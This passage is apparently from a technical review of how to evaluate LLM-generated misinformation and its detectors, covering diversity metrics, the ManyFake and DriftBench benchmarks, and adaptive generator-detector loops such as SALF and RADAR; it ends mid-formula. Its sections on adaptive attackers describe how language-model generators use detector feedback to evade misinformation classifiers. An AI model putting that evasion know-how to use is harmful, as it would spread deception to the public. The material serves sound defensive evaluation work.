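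Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not noise. If reliability is 0.5 for the readers' scores and 1 for the detector's, a true correlation of 0.60 will show up as about 0.42. Kanaan and colleagues' raters often disagreed, so noise probably explains part of their low figure, but not all of it. For the true correlation to be 0.60, the reliability of the human ratings would have to be 0.13 if the judge's scores contained no noise.

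Using more articles also makes the estimated correlation more precise. An observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.11 to 0.47 with 100 articles, and about 0.21 to 0.39 with 400.

The evaluator should also calculate the correlation separately for each generator. If one generator is clumsy and another is polished, detectors and readers would both find the clumsy one's articles easier to spot. This could produce a high overall correlation even if detectors and readers disagreed completely about which of the polished articles were convincing.

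A good result holds only for the generators tested. If a generator later trains against the detector, it will learn whatever gets articles past it, including changes that no reader would notice. The evaluator then has to repeat the check with new articles and new readers.

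## Measuring the diversity of generated misinformation

A generator may write false, fluent and deceptive articles that are all much the same. Evaluators who test a detector on a thousand of them learn little more than they would from one. They therefore also need to measure diversity, which covers at least three things: how much the wording varies from article to article, how many subjects and stories the articles cover, and how many ways of misleading they contain, such as inventing an event or altering one detail of a real one.

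A generator can produce misinformation that is diverse in one way but not in another. It might reword one hoax many times, fit a hundred stories into one template, or cover many subjects in varied language but always invent whole events.

### Mode collapse

In mode collapse, a generator keeps producing a few outputs that have worked before. *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018), which presents a platform for comparing text generators, describes the result as a single sample or a small family of very similar ones. The problem is well known from generative adversarial networks (GANs), the competing systems that LLM-GAN is named after.

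It arises because the usual reward does not measure variety. In the five-round example above, product-recall stories got past the detector more often than other stories at first, so training led the generator to write only those.

Collapse can also be partial, which makes it harder to notice. *The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) examined two image generators trained on a dataset with 1,000 classes of image. Both generators produced all 1,000 classes, so counting classes revealed no problem. The Vendi score, which measures how many really different items a collection contains, was 944 for the original dataset but 867 and 747 for the two generators. Similarly, a misinformation generator could cover every topic on a checklist and still repeat itself within each one.

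### Four measures

**Distinct-n** is the number of different n-word sequences in a collection divided by the total number of n-word sequences. It is 1 if no sequence recurs. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2015), which introduced distinct-1 and distinct-2, divides by the number of words instead, which gives slightly lower figures for longer sequences.

**Self-BLEU** is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in reference texts. Zhu and colleagues proposed scoring each generated text against all the others and averaging the results. A high Self-BLEU means low diversity.

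**Entropy over labelled categories** requires someone to sort the articles first, for example by topic or kind of falsehood. If p1, p2 and so on are the shares of the articles in each category, then

effective number of categories = exp(−(p1·ln p1 + p2·ln p2 + ...))

The sum in the inner brackets, with its minus sign, is the entropy. Its exponential is the effective number of categories. Ten equally common categories give 10, but two categories with shares of 90 and 10 percent give about 1.4.

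The **Vendi score** gives a similar count without labels. The evaluator chooses a similarity function that gives every pair of articles a value, usually from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). These values form a table with n rows and n columns. Dividing the table by n and calculating its eigenvalues gives n numbers, λ1 to λn, that add up to 1. Then

Vendi score = exp(−(λ1·ln λ1 + ... + λn·ln λn))

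If the articles fall into groups of exact copies with nothing in common between groups, each group contributes one eigenvalue equal to its share of the articles, and the other eigenvalues are zero. The score then equals the effective number of categories. Similarities between 0 and 1 give intermediate results.

### Ten paraphrases and ten stories

Suppose two generators each write ten false headlines about an invented town.

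| Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|
| Eastford mayor resigns without warning | Eastford officials confirm bridge collapse |
| Mayor of Eastford steps down | Eastford officials confirm water shortage |
| Town leader quits in Eastford | Eastford officials confirm school closures |
| Eastford loses its mayor suddenly | Eastford officials confirm bank failure |
| Shock exit at Eastford hall | Eastford officials confirm election delay |
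| Eastford mayor leaves her post | Eastford officials confirm museum theft |
| Mayor gives up Eastford job | Eastford officials confirm hospital merger |
| Top Eastford official has quit | Eastford officials confirm train strike |
| Surprise departure for Eastford mayor | Eastford officials confirm factory sale |
| Eastford mayor hands in notice | Eastford officials confirm library fire |

Each headline has five words, and therefore four two-word sequences, so each generator's ten headlines contain 40 sequences. In A's headlines, "Eastford mayor" occurs four times and every other sequence occurs once, so there are 37 different sequences. In B's, two sequences occur in all ten headlines, so there are 22 different sequences.

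| Measure | Generator A | Generator B | More diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 | 0.93 | 0.55 | A |
| Self-BLEU, using single words and pairs (lower is more diverse) | 0.13 | 0.55 | A |
| Vendi score, similarity of wording | 9.7 | 5.3 | A |
| Vendi score, similarity of content | 1.6 | 9.6 | B |
| Effective number of stories | 1 | 10 | B |
| Effective number of kinds of falsehood | 1 | 1 | Neither |

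For wording, the similarity of two headlines is the share of word pairs they have in common. For content, the calculation assumes a similarity of 0.9 between two paraphrases and 0.1 between two different stories. Generator A then has one eigenvalue of 0.91 and nine of 0.01, so its score is about 1.6.

A researcher who reported only distinct-2 or Self-BLEU would conclude that generator A is much more diverse, although it repeats one false claim ten times. Either generator can get the higher Vendi score, depending on the similarity function, so the score is close to meaningless unless that function is stated. The last row needs labels because both generators only invent events, which neither shared words nor similar subject matter would reveal.

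### How well the measures work

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, ran a larger version of this comparison. They asked crowdworkers to write five different responses to a prompt, then to pick one and rephrase it five times. A good measure of diversity of content should separate the two kinds of set. With the best cut-off, distinct-n sorted 67 to 77 percent of the sets correctly across three writing tasks, where guessing would get 50 percent. A measure based on sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers, got 79 to 90 percent, and human ratings got 81 to 95 percent. All of these scores are slightly too high because the cut-offs were chosen to suit the same data.

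*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues had language models write sets of four sentences, then replaced two sentences in each set with paraphrases of a third. For GPT-4 Turbo's sentences, distinct-4 fell only from 93.0 to 89.9 percent, while a Vendi score based on embeddings fell from 2.67 to 2.08. When the researchers shuffled the words of the original sentences into nonsense, distinct-4 rose to 99.9 percent.

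Both comparisons used short texts, and diversity is harder to measure in news articles. Two long articles about the same hospital may have very similar embeddings even if one invents a scandal and the other changes a single figure. Embeddings are a reasonable way to measure diversity of topic, but people or a carefully checked model still have to label the kinds of falsehood.

Length also affects the scores. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares measures on news articles and summaries. One measure adds the distinct-n ratios for sequences of one to four words, for a maximum score of 4. Full articles, averaging 452 words, scored 2.64, while their first three sentences scored 3.04, because longer texts repeat common phrases more often. The paper recommends always reporting length and suggests cutting all texts to the same length as a crude correction. The number of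 articles should match too, since a Vendi score can't exceed the number of articles in the sample.

Averaging the similarity of all pairs is also common, but it can hide duplicates. If 100 articles consist of ten unrelated stories with ten copies of each, their average dissimilarity is 0.90, counting each article's comparison with itself. For 100 completely different articles it is 0.99, so the two collections look almost equally diverse, although their Vendi scores are 10 and 100. Friedman and Dieng found a real case among models that generate molecules. One model was among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but ranked last by Vendi score because it produced many exact duplicates.

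*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) offers versions of the Vendi score that differ in their sensitivity to rare and common items. Suppose half of 100 articles are copies of one hoax and the other 50 are all different. The standard score is about 14. The order 0.5 score, which gives more weight to rare items, is about 33, and the infinite-order score, which is the most sensitive to duplicates, is 2. The paper recommends reporting a low-order score for diversity together with the infinite-order score for duplication. This seems like good advice for misinformation generators, because the infinite-order score gives an early warning of mode collapse.

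### Counting only valid articles

Shuffled nonsense scored well on distinct-4, and it can also score well on better measures. On the embedding-based Vendi score, the shuffled sentences got 2.72, slightly above the originals' 2.67. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can score highly and that evaluators need a separate measure of quality. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) says that texts should meet a basic quality standard before anyone measures their semantic diversity.

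An article also has to be false to count as misinformation. A generator that often fails to falsify its source material may produce accurate reports on dozens of subjects, which would raise its diversity score but add nothing to a test of false articles. Evaluators therefore have to check validity and readability before they measure diversity.

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, combine the two steps in what they call effective semantic diversity:

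effective diversity = number of different valid outputs / total number of outputs

Suppose one generator writes 1,000 articles, of which 600 are false and contain 150 different false claims. Its effective diversity is 150 divided by 1,000, or 0.15. A second generator also writes 1,000 articles, but 950 are false and contain 190 different false claims, so its effective diversity is 0.19. The second generator repeats itself more, since only 20 percent of its false articles make a new claim, compared with 25 percent for the first, but it produces more different false claims from the same number of attempts.

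Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in a harmless setting. They gave language models 108 open-ended programming tasks and sampled 32 programs for each. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors, and two programs as the same if they gave the same outputs. Models with only their initial training on text looked the most diverse when judged by embeddings alone, but very few of their programs were valid. Models trained further on human preferences had more duplicates among their valid programs than models trained further only on example answers, but they produced so many more valid programs that their effective diversity was higher.

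Evaluators should be careful with the paper's other version, which compares pairs of outputs, because it counts a valid output and an invalid one as different. Sixteen copies of one working program plus sixteen broken programs would score 0.52, while 32 copies of the working program would score 0. Breaking half the outputs would thus raise a score that is supposed to reward validity, a problem the simple count avoids.

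### The trade-off between quality and diversity

A generator can usually gain quality by giving up diversity. The simplest way is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model chooses less likely words. If the model gives two possible next words probabilities of 80 and 20 percent at temperature 1, these become 94 and 6 percent at temperature 0.5, and 67 and 33 percent at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely word, so it writes the same text every time for a given prompt.

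*Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues, 2018) showed how badly measuring only quality can mislead researchers. Several teams had reported that GANs wrote better text than ordinary language models, but most had not measured diversity. On one standard quality test, where lower scores are better, four published GANs scored between 6.91 and 8.74, and an ordinary model scored 9.40. Lowering the ordinary model's temperature to 0.4 brought its score to 5.50. At 0.001 it got the best score, 4.58, while writing almost the same sentence again and again.

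One quality score and one diversity score aren't always enough to compare two generators. If generator A has better quality and generator B has more diversity, B might match A's quality at a lower temperature and still be more diverse. Caccia and colleagues ran each model at a range of temperatures and plotted quality against diversity. A model is clearly better if it has higher quality at every level of diversity, and the ordinary models beat the GANs by this standard.

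The models in that study are long obsolete, but *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) reports that language models still often show a pronounced trade-off between validity and diversity, whatever method they use to choose words. It measures diversity only over valid outputs, as the effective number of different outputs relative to how many valid ones exist.

A misinformation generator's quality could be the share of its articles that are false and readable, or the share that readers believe. An evaluator who can't run many settings should at least compare generators at similar levels of diversity. Raising the temperature may also add the wrong sort of diversity. With GPT-2 completing short prompts, Tevet and Berant found a rank correlation of 0.91 between temperature and distinct-n but only 0.79 between temperature and human ratings of diversity. They concluded that temperature mostly changes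 how a model says something and has less effect on what it says.

### ManyFake and the mix of falsehoods

ManyFake, the benchmark of 6,798 machine-written articles, is diverse by design. Wang and colleagues collected 4,000 claims from Snopes, half true and half false, and sorted them into eight topics. They then produced six kinds of false article in equal numbers and with the same mix of topics, so differences in detection between kinds can't be due to topic. GPT-5 mini wrote five of the kinds, and a small Qwen model revised the articles. Half of the benchmark's articles went through one to three successive revisions, while for each of the others the model made three versions and kept the one it rated most convincing.

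The table gives the percentage of articles that three detectors flagged. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash used a moderate amount of reasoning.

| Kind of article | Gemini 3 Flash, successive revisions | Gemini 3 Flash, best of three | GPT-5.1, successive revisions | GPT-4o, successive revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion of a false statement | 94.7 | 95.4 | 87.6 | 29.2 |
| Directly prompted fabrication | 91.5 | 90.1 | 67.4 | 10.4 |
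| Claim in an invented context | 78.1 | 70.2 | 56.5 | 1.6 |
| Imitation of a real article's style | 74.9 | 76.6 | 63.7 | 12.4 |
| Minor misrepresentation | 66.0 | 60.7 | 51.7 | 1.6 |
| True claim with mismatched context | 65.8 | 63.2 | 47.3 | 1.8 |
| Average | 78.5 | 76.1 | 62.4 | 9.5 |

Each figure in the first six rows comes from about 565 articles, so sampling error is at most about four percentage points either way, far smaller than the gap between fabrications and minor misrepresentations. These detectors date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may well do better on the subtle kinds of misinformation.

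A detector's overall recall is the average of its recall on each kind of misinformation, weighted by that kind's share of the mix. Gemini 3 Flash would therefore catch 89.0 percent of a mix of 90 percent directly prompted fabrications and 10 percent minor misrepresentations, but only 68.6 percent if the shares were reversed. The effective number of kinds is 1.4 in both cases. A diversity score can show that a generator's output has narrowed, but evaluators also need the shares to know whether it has moved towards falsehoods that are easy or hard to detect.

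The benchmark also has gaps. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the style imitations because GPT-5 mini couldn't open web pages, so the figures for that kind don't separate the effect of the kind from the effect of the model that wrote it. The automatic repetition check looks for overused words within one article, so it would not detect similar articles. The benchmark has 1,133 articles of each of six kinds, which guarantees a variety of kinds but doesn't measure how varied the articles within each kind are.

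ManyFake contains no true articles, so "accuracy" on it is just recall. A detector that responded to unfamiliar variety by labeling everything fake would therefore appear to improve.

### DriftBench and variety in images

This happened to three detectors in DriftBench, a benchmark of 16,000 news items, each an image paired with a text. In *Drifting Away from Truth*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) started from 2,000 real pairs and 2,000 fake ones, which combine an image from one true report with the text of another. They made six varied versions. Three keep the real news real and change its image, its wording or both. The other three are fake, with either a new version of the original image, a fabricated text, or a fabricated text and image together. GPT-4o wrote the texts and two FLUX models made the images.

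The next table shows how six detectors performed when only the images changed. The first three are general-purpose models that accept images, and the last three are systems designed for this task. The false alarm rates are 100 percent minus the published recall on real news.

| Detector | Recall, original images | Recall, new images | False alarm rate, original images | False alarm rate, new images |
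|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 91.1% | 93.1% | 24.4% | 64.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.5% | 91.4% | 10.8% | 46.5% |
| Qwen-VL | 56.3% | 64.7% | 8.9% | 37.3% |
| CMIE | 88.2% | 72.1% | 6.4% | 27.2% |
| SNIFFER | 76.2% | 71.1% | 6.8% | 24.0% |
| LEMMA | 66.5% | 54.7% | 7.2% | 16.9% |

On the new images, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen-VL all caught more fakes, but they also flagged far more real news as fake. Researchers who tested only fake items would have missed the second change and concluded that the three models coped well. The three specialised systems caught fewer fakes and flagged more real news.

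Li and colleagues report an average fall in F1 of 14.8 percent. This is a fall in percentage points, and it matches the average over these six detectors and both classes with new images. Rewording the text had little effect, so the figure shouldn't be used to estimate how varied wording affects a text detector. New images lower F1 partly because some detectors retrieve web pages containing the same image, and a newly generated image has no such pages.

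Three graduate students compared 160 altered items with their originals and found that the core meaning was preserved in 98.6 percent of cases for real news and 96.6 percent for fake news. The labels are still a problem, however, because a synthetic picture presented as a photograph of a real event may mislead readers even if its subject matches the original. Some of the "false alarms" on real news with new images may therefore be reasonable, and also asking annotators whether each picture was misleading could separate these from real mistakes.

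## Testing generators and detectors against each other over several rounds

A detector's recall on a fixed set of articles, however varied, measures its performance against a generator that doesn't adapt to it. People who spread misinformation can see which stories get past a detector and rewrite the rest. Some researchers simulate this by letting the generator adapt to the detector's classifications, updating the detector on the new articles, and repeating both steps.

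### Fixed and adaptive attackers

An adaptive attacker changes its articles in response to the detector's verdicts, while a fixed attacker does not. Once developers release a detector, an adaptive attacker can keep testing articles on it, but the developers need time to collect and label new examples. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, call this the disadvantage of moving first. In their experiments on authorship detection, the commercial detector Pangram caught 96 percent of ordinary machine-written text but only 27 percent of text adapted to evade it.

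In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) found that modern misinformation detection systems looked robust against weak attackers, which evaded them at most 3.9 percent of the time. Stronger attackers evaded the same systems 20 to 40 percent of the time. They call the comparison "structurally asymmetric" because the weak attackers had to work through stand-in models.

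An evasion rate therefore means little unless the evaluator also describes the attacker's situation, including what information the attacker gets from the detector. The attacker may get no information, or it may get only a verdict, a probability, a written explanation, or access to the detector's internal workings. A generator that needs detailed explanations to evade detection is less worrying if the real detector gives only a verdict.

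The number of tries matters just as much. If each try evades the detector with probability e, and the tries are independent, then

chance of evasion within k tries = 1 − (1 − e)^k

If e, the chance that a single try gets past the detector, is 10 percent, at least one of ten independent tries will succeed 65 percent of the time. But tries at the same story are rarely independent. If half the stories never get through and each try at the other half has a 20 percent chance, the average rate for a single try is still 10 percent, but ten tries succeed for only 45 percent of stories. Evaluators should therefore measure the success rate at the number of tries they care about instead of calculating it from the rate for a single try.

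More tries also make mislabelling worse. If 7 percent of tries leave the story true, there is about a 52 percent chance that at least one of ten tries will, so someone needs to check the winning articles.

Evaluators also need to report how many rounds they ran and which side they updated last, because the detector's recall tends to look high just after it has trained on the generator's latest articles and low just after the generator has adapted.

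### SALF

Tian and colleagues propose SALF (Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework) as an improvement on LLM-GAN. Its generator and detector are general-purpose language models whose weights stay the same, and only their written instructions change.

DeepSeek V3, a Chinese open-weight model, rewrites existing fake stories from Weibo21 and GossipCop. Copies of GPT-4o mini then debate whether each story is true, and another model instance reads the debate and gives a verdict. The system uses the transcript to revise the generator's instructions. Whenever the detector misses a fake, the system also copies the core of the generator's instructions into the detector's. This gives each side far more information about the other than a real attacker or detector would normally have.

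Each side has a reward function:

detector's reward = 1 − evasion rate

generator's reward = α × evasion rate + (1 − α) × similarity

A language model scores similarity from 0 to 1, based on how closely the rewritten story matches the meaning of the original fake. Tian and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives evasion and similarity equal weight. Training stops when neither reward improves by more than a threshold such as 0.05, or after a maximum number of rounds.

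The detector's reward ignores false alarms, so a detector that flags everything gets a perfect score of 1. The similarity term in the generator's reward is a sensible safeguard, but it makes the stopping rule rather insensitive. If similarity stays constant, evasion has to rise by more than 10 percentage points in a round to count as progress.

On GossipCop, the evasion rate was 55.1 percent after one round and 59.4 percent after two, while similarity fell from 0.896 to 0.885. The reward rose from 0.724 to 0.739, and Tian and colleagues concluded that the system was close to convergence. They do not say which version of the detector they used for the second evasion rate. The generator gained about 4 points if it was the original detector, or about 13 if it was the updated one, which missed only 46.6 percent of the first-round articles.

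Tian and colleagues also measured the generator's effect on five other detectors by testing them on the original fakes and the first-round versions. ENDEF is a small trained classifier, ARG combines a small model with a large one, and ARG-D is a cheaper version of ARG that runs without the large model. The table gives F1 scores for fakes.

| Detector | Weibo21, original | Weibo21, rewritten | GossipCop, original | GossipCop, rewritten |
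|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.673 | 0.186 | 0.452 | 0.138 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.723 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.119 |
| ENDEF | 0.711 | 0.495 | 0.611 | 0.587 |
| ARG | 0.764 | 0.552 | 0.656 | 0.565 |
| ARG-D | 0.745 | 0.360 | 0.619 | 0.501 |
| Average relative fall | | 53.4% | | 34.2% |

The averages are relative falls. In absolute terms, F1 dropped by about 38 points on the Chinese dataset and 15 on the English one. The individual falls range from 4 percent for ENDEF on GossipCop to 85 percent for DeepSeek V3 on Weibo21.

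Tian and colleagues conclude that large language models are more vulnerable to machine-written fake articles than traditional detectors are. That may be true, but the two models whose performance dropped most had both helped produce the articles. GPT-4o mini ran the debates that guided the rewriting, and DeepSeek V3 did the rewriting. A fairer comparison would include large language models that did neither.

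The experiment also lacks a fixed attacker. Tian and colleagues compare the original stories with SALF's versions, but not with versions that DeepSeek V3 rewrote once without feedback. Some of the fall may come simply from rewriting by a language model.

One result in the table doesn't fit the design. SALF rewrote only the fakes, so any extra errors should be missed fakes. Accuracy and F1 together give the number of fakes a detector caught:

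caught fakes as a share of all articles = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

On GossipCop, ARG's accuracy fell from 87.9 to 79.6 percent, yet according to the formula, the fakes it caught rose from 11.5 to 13.2 percent of all articles. ARG must therefore have flagged many more true articles as fake, even though the true articles should have been the same as before. The other nine comparisons fit the design to within about a percentage point, so something else probably changed in this one.

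A second round of rewriting lowered ARG's F1 a little further, to 0.516 on Weibo21 and 0.504 on GossipCop. ARG did not adapt, so these figures measure the generator's progress against a fixed detector.

For the model arena, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 compared each original fake story with its rewritten version. Both judged the rewritten stories more credible, though DeepSeek V3 may have favoured its own writing. No rival generator took part, so the arena can show only that the rewritten stories looked better than the originals.

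In the human test, evaluators judged 100 rewritten fakes and 100 real stories from each dataset. The published accuracy and F1 scores imply approximate recall and false alarm rates, assuming that half the stories in each sample were fake.

| Stories | Fakes flagged | Real stories flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo21, original fakes | 67% | 22% | 1.2 |
| Weibo21, rewritten fakes | 40% | 17% | 0.7 |
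| GossipCop, rewritten fakes | 14% | 18% | −0.2 |

These figures suggest that the rewritten Chinese stories were harder to tell from real news, and that evaluators could not tell the rewritten English ones apart from it at all. The table omits the original GossipCop stories because their scores can't come from a sample that is half fake. An accuracy of 0.812 on such a sample would require an F1 of at least 0.77, but the published F1 is 0.615. The sample must have contained a smaller share of fakes, so the reported 65 percent fall in human F1 on GossipCop compares samples with different shares of fakes.

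The paper's limitations section refers to "the absence of direct human evaluation in this study" and mentions only a preliminary check that 100 samples had kept their meaning. That is hard to reconcile with a test in which people classified hundreds of stories as real or fake. The section may be left over from an earlier draft, but the paper also doesn't report how many evaluators took part. The human results are therefore weak evidence, although they point in the same direction as the automatic ones.

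SALF's detector improved much less than its generator. After one update, the share of rewritten fakes the detector caught rose from 16.5 to 21.7 percent in Chinese and from 44.9 to 53.4 percent in English.

This test contained only fakes, so every flagged article was a correct detection and precision was always 1. F1 then equals 2 × recall / (1 + recall), so the F1 gains that Tian and colleagues emphasise, 7.3 and 7.7 points, only restate the gains in recall. These gains may also have come with more false alarms, since instructions about how a generator works could make a detector more likely to flag any article, real or fake.

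### RADAR

RADAR, Ma and colleagues' system, includes a comparison with a fixed attacker, and SALF does not. In each of five rounds, a small language model rewrites the same 500 true stories to make them false. The detector, a DeBERTa classifier, then trains on the false versions and 500 newly chosen true stories.

The adaptive generator receives the detector's probability, the words that most influenced the verdict, a written critique of its last attempt, and an earlier article that evaded the detector. In the version with a fixed attacker, the generator writes the same number of articles per round but receives no feedback.

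The next table gives the ROC-AUC of the resulting detectors, all of which use retrieval. Both test sets come from generators not used in training. GPT-4o wrote the false NBC News stories from Chen and colleagues, and GPT-5.3 Instant wrote the other set.

| Generator used in training | NBC stories, fixed attacker | NBC stories, adaptive attacker | GPT-5.3 Instant, fixed attacker | GPT-5.3 Instant, adaptive attacker |
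|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 71.4 | 74.2 | 63.9 | 69.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 68.3 | 75.1 | 63.2 | 69.4 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 69.9 | 75.6 | 66.5 | 69.6 |

Training against the adaptive attacker gave better results in all six comparisons, by about 3 to 7 points, and in all six without retrieval, by 6 to 9 points. This is decent evidence that adaptation helps produce a better detector.

The size of the benefit is less certain, because Ma and colleagues leave repeated runs to future work. Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of the noise. They removed both the critique and the example of a successful article, which leaves a generator that barely adapts and makes the procedure nearly the same as using the fixed attacker. The detectors scored 66.5, 72.5 and 71.2 on the NBC stories, which is 4.9 points below, 4.2 above and 1.3 above the scores for the fixed attacker. Some of the gaps in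 the main comparison could easily be partly due to chance.

RADAR hardly changes the generator's weights. After each round, it takes one small training step on a single successful article, with a penalty for moving away from the original model, for a total of five steps over five rounds. Most of the adaptation comes from the feedback and examples in the prompt, so the generator remains essentially the same model throughout.

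Ma and colleagues never score the generated articles, not even by counting how many get past the detector in each round. Their results therefore show only that feedback made the articles more useful for training a detector, not that it made them more deceptive.

RADAR's generator can also retrieve news articles to use as examples of style. The table shows the detector's ROC-AUC on the NBC stories when neither system, only one, or both use retrieval.

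| Generator used in training | No retrieval | Generator only | Detector only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 59.4 | 61.7 | 71.9 | 74.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 53.7 | 59.7 | 65.4 | 75.1 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 65.9 | 68.4 | 72.0 | 75.6 |

Retrieval for the detector added 6 to 15 points, while retrieval for the generator added 2 to 10. The generator's retrieval probably helped by making the training articles more realistic, but without scores for those articles this is a guess.

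### A table of generators against detectors

SALF reports results for only a few pairings of its generator and detector versions, and RADAR reports results only for its detectors against outside generators. Researchers can learn more by saving both systems after every round and testing every generator against every detector. *MAGIC* (2026), which studies attempts to make language models give harmful answers, reports this kind of comparison for attackers and defenders from different training stages.

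In the hypothetical example below, the generator adapts to the latest detector in each round, and the detector then trains on the new articles. Each detector is also tested on articles from a held-out generator, which no detector trains on. The figures are recall on articles kept out of training, with each detector's threshold set so that it wrongly flags 10 percent of the same set of true articles.

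| Source of the false articles | Round 1 detector | Round 2 detector | Round 3 detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 generator | 80% | 72% | 60% |
| Round 2 generator | 55% | 82% | 76% |
| Round 3 generator | 40% | 58% | 84% |
| Held-out generator | 62% | 64% | 63% |

There are several ways to summarise these results.

| Summary | Round 1 detector | Round 2 detector | Round 3 detector |
|---|---|---|---|
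| Diagonal: recall against the generator from the same round | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Average over the three adaptive generators | 58% | 71% | 73% |
| Worst case among the three | 40% | 58% | 60% |
| Recall against the held-out generator | 62% | 64% | 63% |

Researchers who record recall only at the end of each round see just the diagonal, which rises by 4 points and does not show that both systems changed a great deal. The round 1 detector catches 80 percent of the first generator's articles but only 40 percent of the third's, so the generator got much better at evading that detector. Training the detector in each round made up for this.

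The average, which rises from 58 to 73 percent, shows the detector's progress better. It is a reasonable summary if the detector will face old and new kinds of article in equal numbers. If the new kinds will be more common, the evaluator should give them more weight.

The worst case matters more if an attacker can choose which generator to use. For the round 3 detector, the worst case is the round 1 generator. Recall on that generator's articles has fallen from 80 to 60 percent, and an attacker could exploit this by going back to it. Neither the diagonal nor the average shows this drop. Mixing some old articles into each round of training might prevent it.

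The result on the held-out generator is the least encouraging. Recall stays between 62 and 64 percent, so after three rounds of training the detector has learned to recognise little beyond one family of generators. RADAR's detectors did better on this kind of test because training against an adaptive attacker raised their scores on generators not used in training.

Estimating a detector's worst-case recall across generators takes many articles, because the lowest of several noisy results tends to be too low. Suppose a detector's true recall is 70 percent against each of three generators. With 100 articles from each, the lowest measured recall will be about 66 percent on average. With 1,000 from each, it will be about 69 percent.

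The table also depends on correct labels. Suppose fact-checkers find that 5 percent of the first generator's articles are true, 7 percent of the second's and 30 percent of the third's. If the round 1 detector flags these at the same rate as other true articles, its recall on the false ones is about 84, 58 and 53 percent, instead of the measured 80, 55 and 40. Most of the third generator's apparent gain over the second came from articles that were true.

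Refusals and articles that call themselves fiction can inflate the detector's score. *ACEA* (2026), an arena for attacks on language models, handles a similar problem by scoring each side separately and crediting the defence only with attacks it stopped itself. For misinformation, evaluators could report each generator's validity, quality, deceptiveness and diversity next to its row in the table.

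Testing every pairing takes fairly little compute, since the articles already exist. With five rounds and 500 test articles per round, the 25 pairings would need 12,500 verdicts, which a small classifier can produce quickly. Human checks take more work, but the amount depends on the number of generators, not the number of pairings.

### Shared tasks with teams on both sides

Researchers who build both a generator and a detector may put more effort into one of them. A shared task, in which separate teams work on a problem set by organisers, can reduce this risk by giving the two jobs to different people. In the main example, the "Voight-Kampff" task, teams at PAN, a workshop on text forensics, build detectors, while teams at ELOQUENT, a workshop on evaluating language models, submit machine-written texts meant to fool them. The task tests whether detectors can tell if a person or a machine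 wrote a text, not whether the text is true, but its design would also suit misinformation.

*Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) compared 43 detectors, including 13 baselines, on 70 versions of the test. In this first edition of the task, each detector received one human-written and one machine-written text and had to identify the human-written one. The final ranking used the average score minus half a standard deviation, which penalised detectors whose results varied a lot.

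The ranking over all 70 versions of the test differed considerably from the ranking on the main version. One team fell from second to fourteenth, although the organisers had to estimate some of its scores because its program failed on short texts. Another team rose from ninth to third. The same team won both rankings, scoring 0.995 on the main version and 0.924 over all versions.

The 2025 edition was harder because detectors had to judge one text at a time. In *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025) report on 24 detectors and ten sets of machine-written texts (13 according to the abstract) from five teams. Detectors mistook an average of 8 to 63 percent of the texts for human writing, depending on the set. Each set had only 22 texts, so small differences between the generating teams mean little.

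The organisers judged these sets only by how often they fooled the detectors, not by whether they were well written or covered the required content. In the organisers' own experiments, the alteration that evaded detection most often also badly damaged the text, sometimes leaving strings of repeated punctuation or apparently random words. They advise readers to treat that result with caution. A minimum quality standard would have prevented this problem.

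The scoring also penalized detectors too little for false alarms. One system flagged every human-written text as machine-written, yet it got an overall score of 0.870 and finished ahead of three other teams. This was possible because the ranking did not directly include the false alarm rate and most of the test texts were machine-written. The winning system had a false alarm rate of 0.6 percent and missed 1.8 percent of machine-written texts.

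Each yearly edition amounts to one round. *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (2026) says that only one of the four sets submitted in 2024 beat the organisers' unmodified GPT-3.5 baseline, while the best results in 2025 were far better. The task changed from pairs of texts to single texts between those years, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to better generators. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) announced that the contest between generators and detectors would continue.

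PAN teams submit their detectors as software that organisers can rerun, so organisers should be able to test the 2024 detectors on the 2025 texts and vice versa, after adapting the detectors to the different formats. They could then begin to compare how each year's detectors perform against each year's generators. A misinformation version would also need fact-checkers to confirm that the submitted articles are false, and it would need true articles written by the same models to measure false alarms.

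## What test results say about a detector in use

Many tests use roughly equal numbers of true and false articles. A detector in use may screen news in which only one article in a hundred is false. Even if its recall and false alarm rate stay the same, most of the articles it flags may be true.

### Base rates

The base rate is the share of incoming articles that are false. Suppose it is 1 percent, and a detector with a recall of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 5 percent screens 10,000 articles. The detector flags 90 of the 100 false articles and 495 of the 9,900 true ones, so only about 15 percent of its 585 flags are correct. If the false alarm rate were 0.5 percent, the detector would flag about 50 true articles, and about 65 percent of its flags would be correct.

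If b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false alarm rate, then

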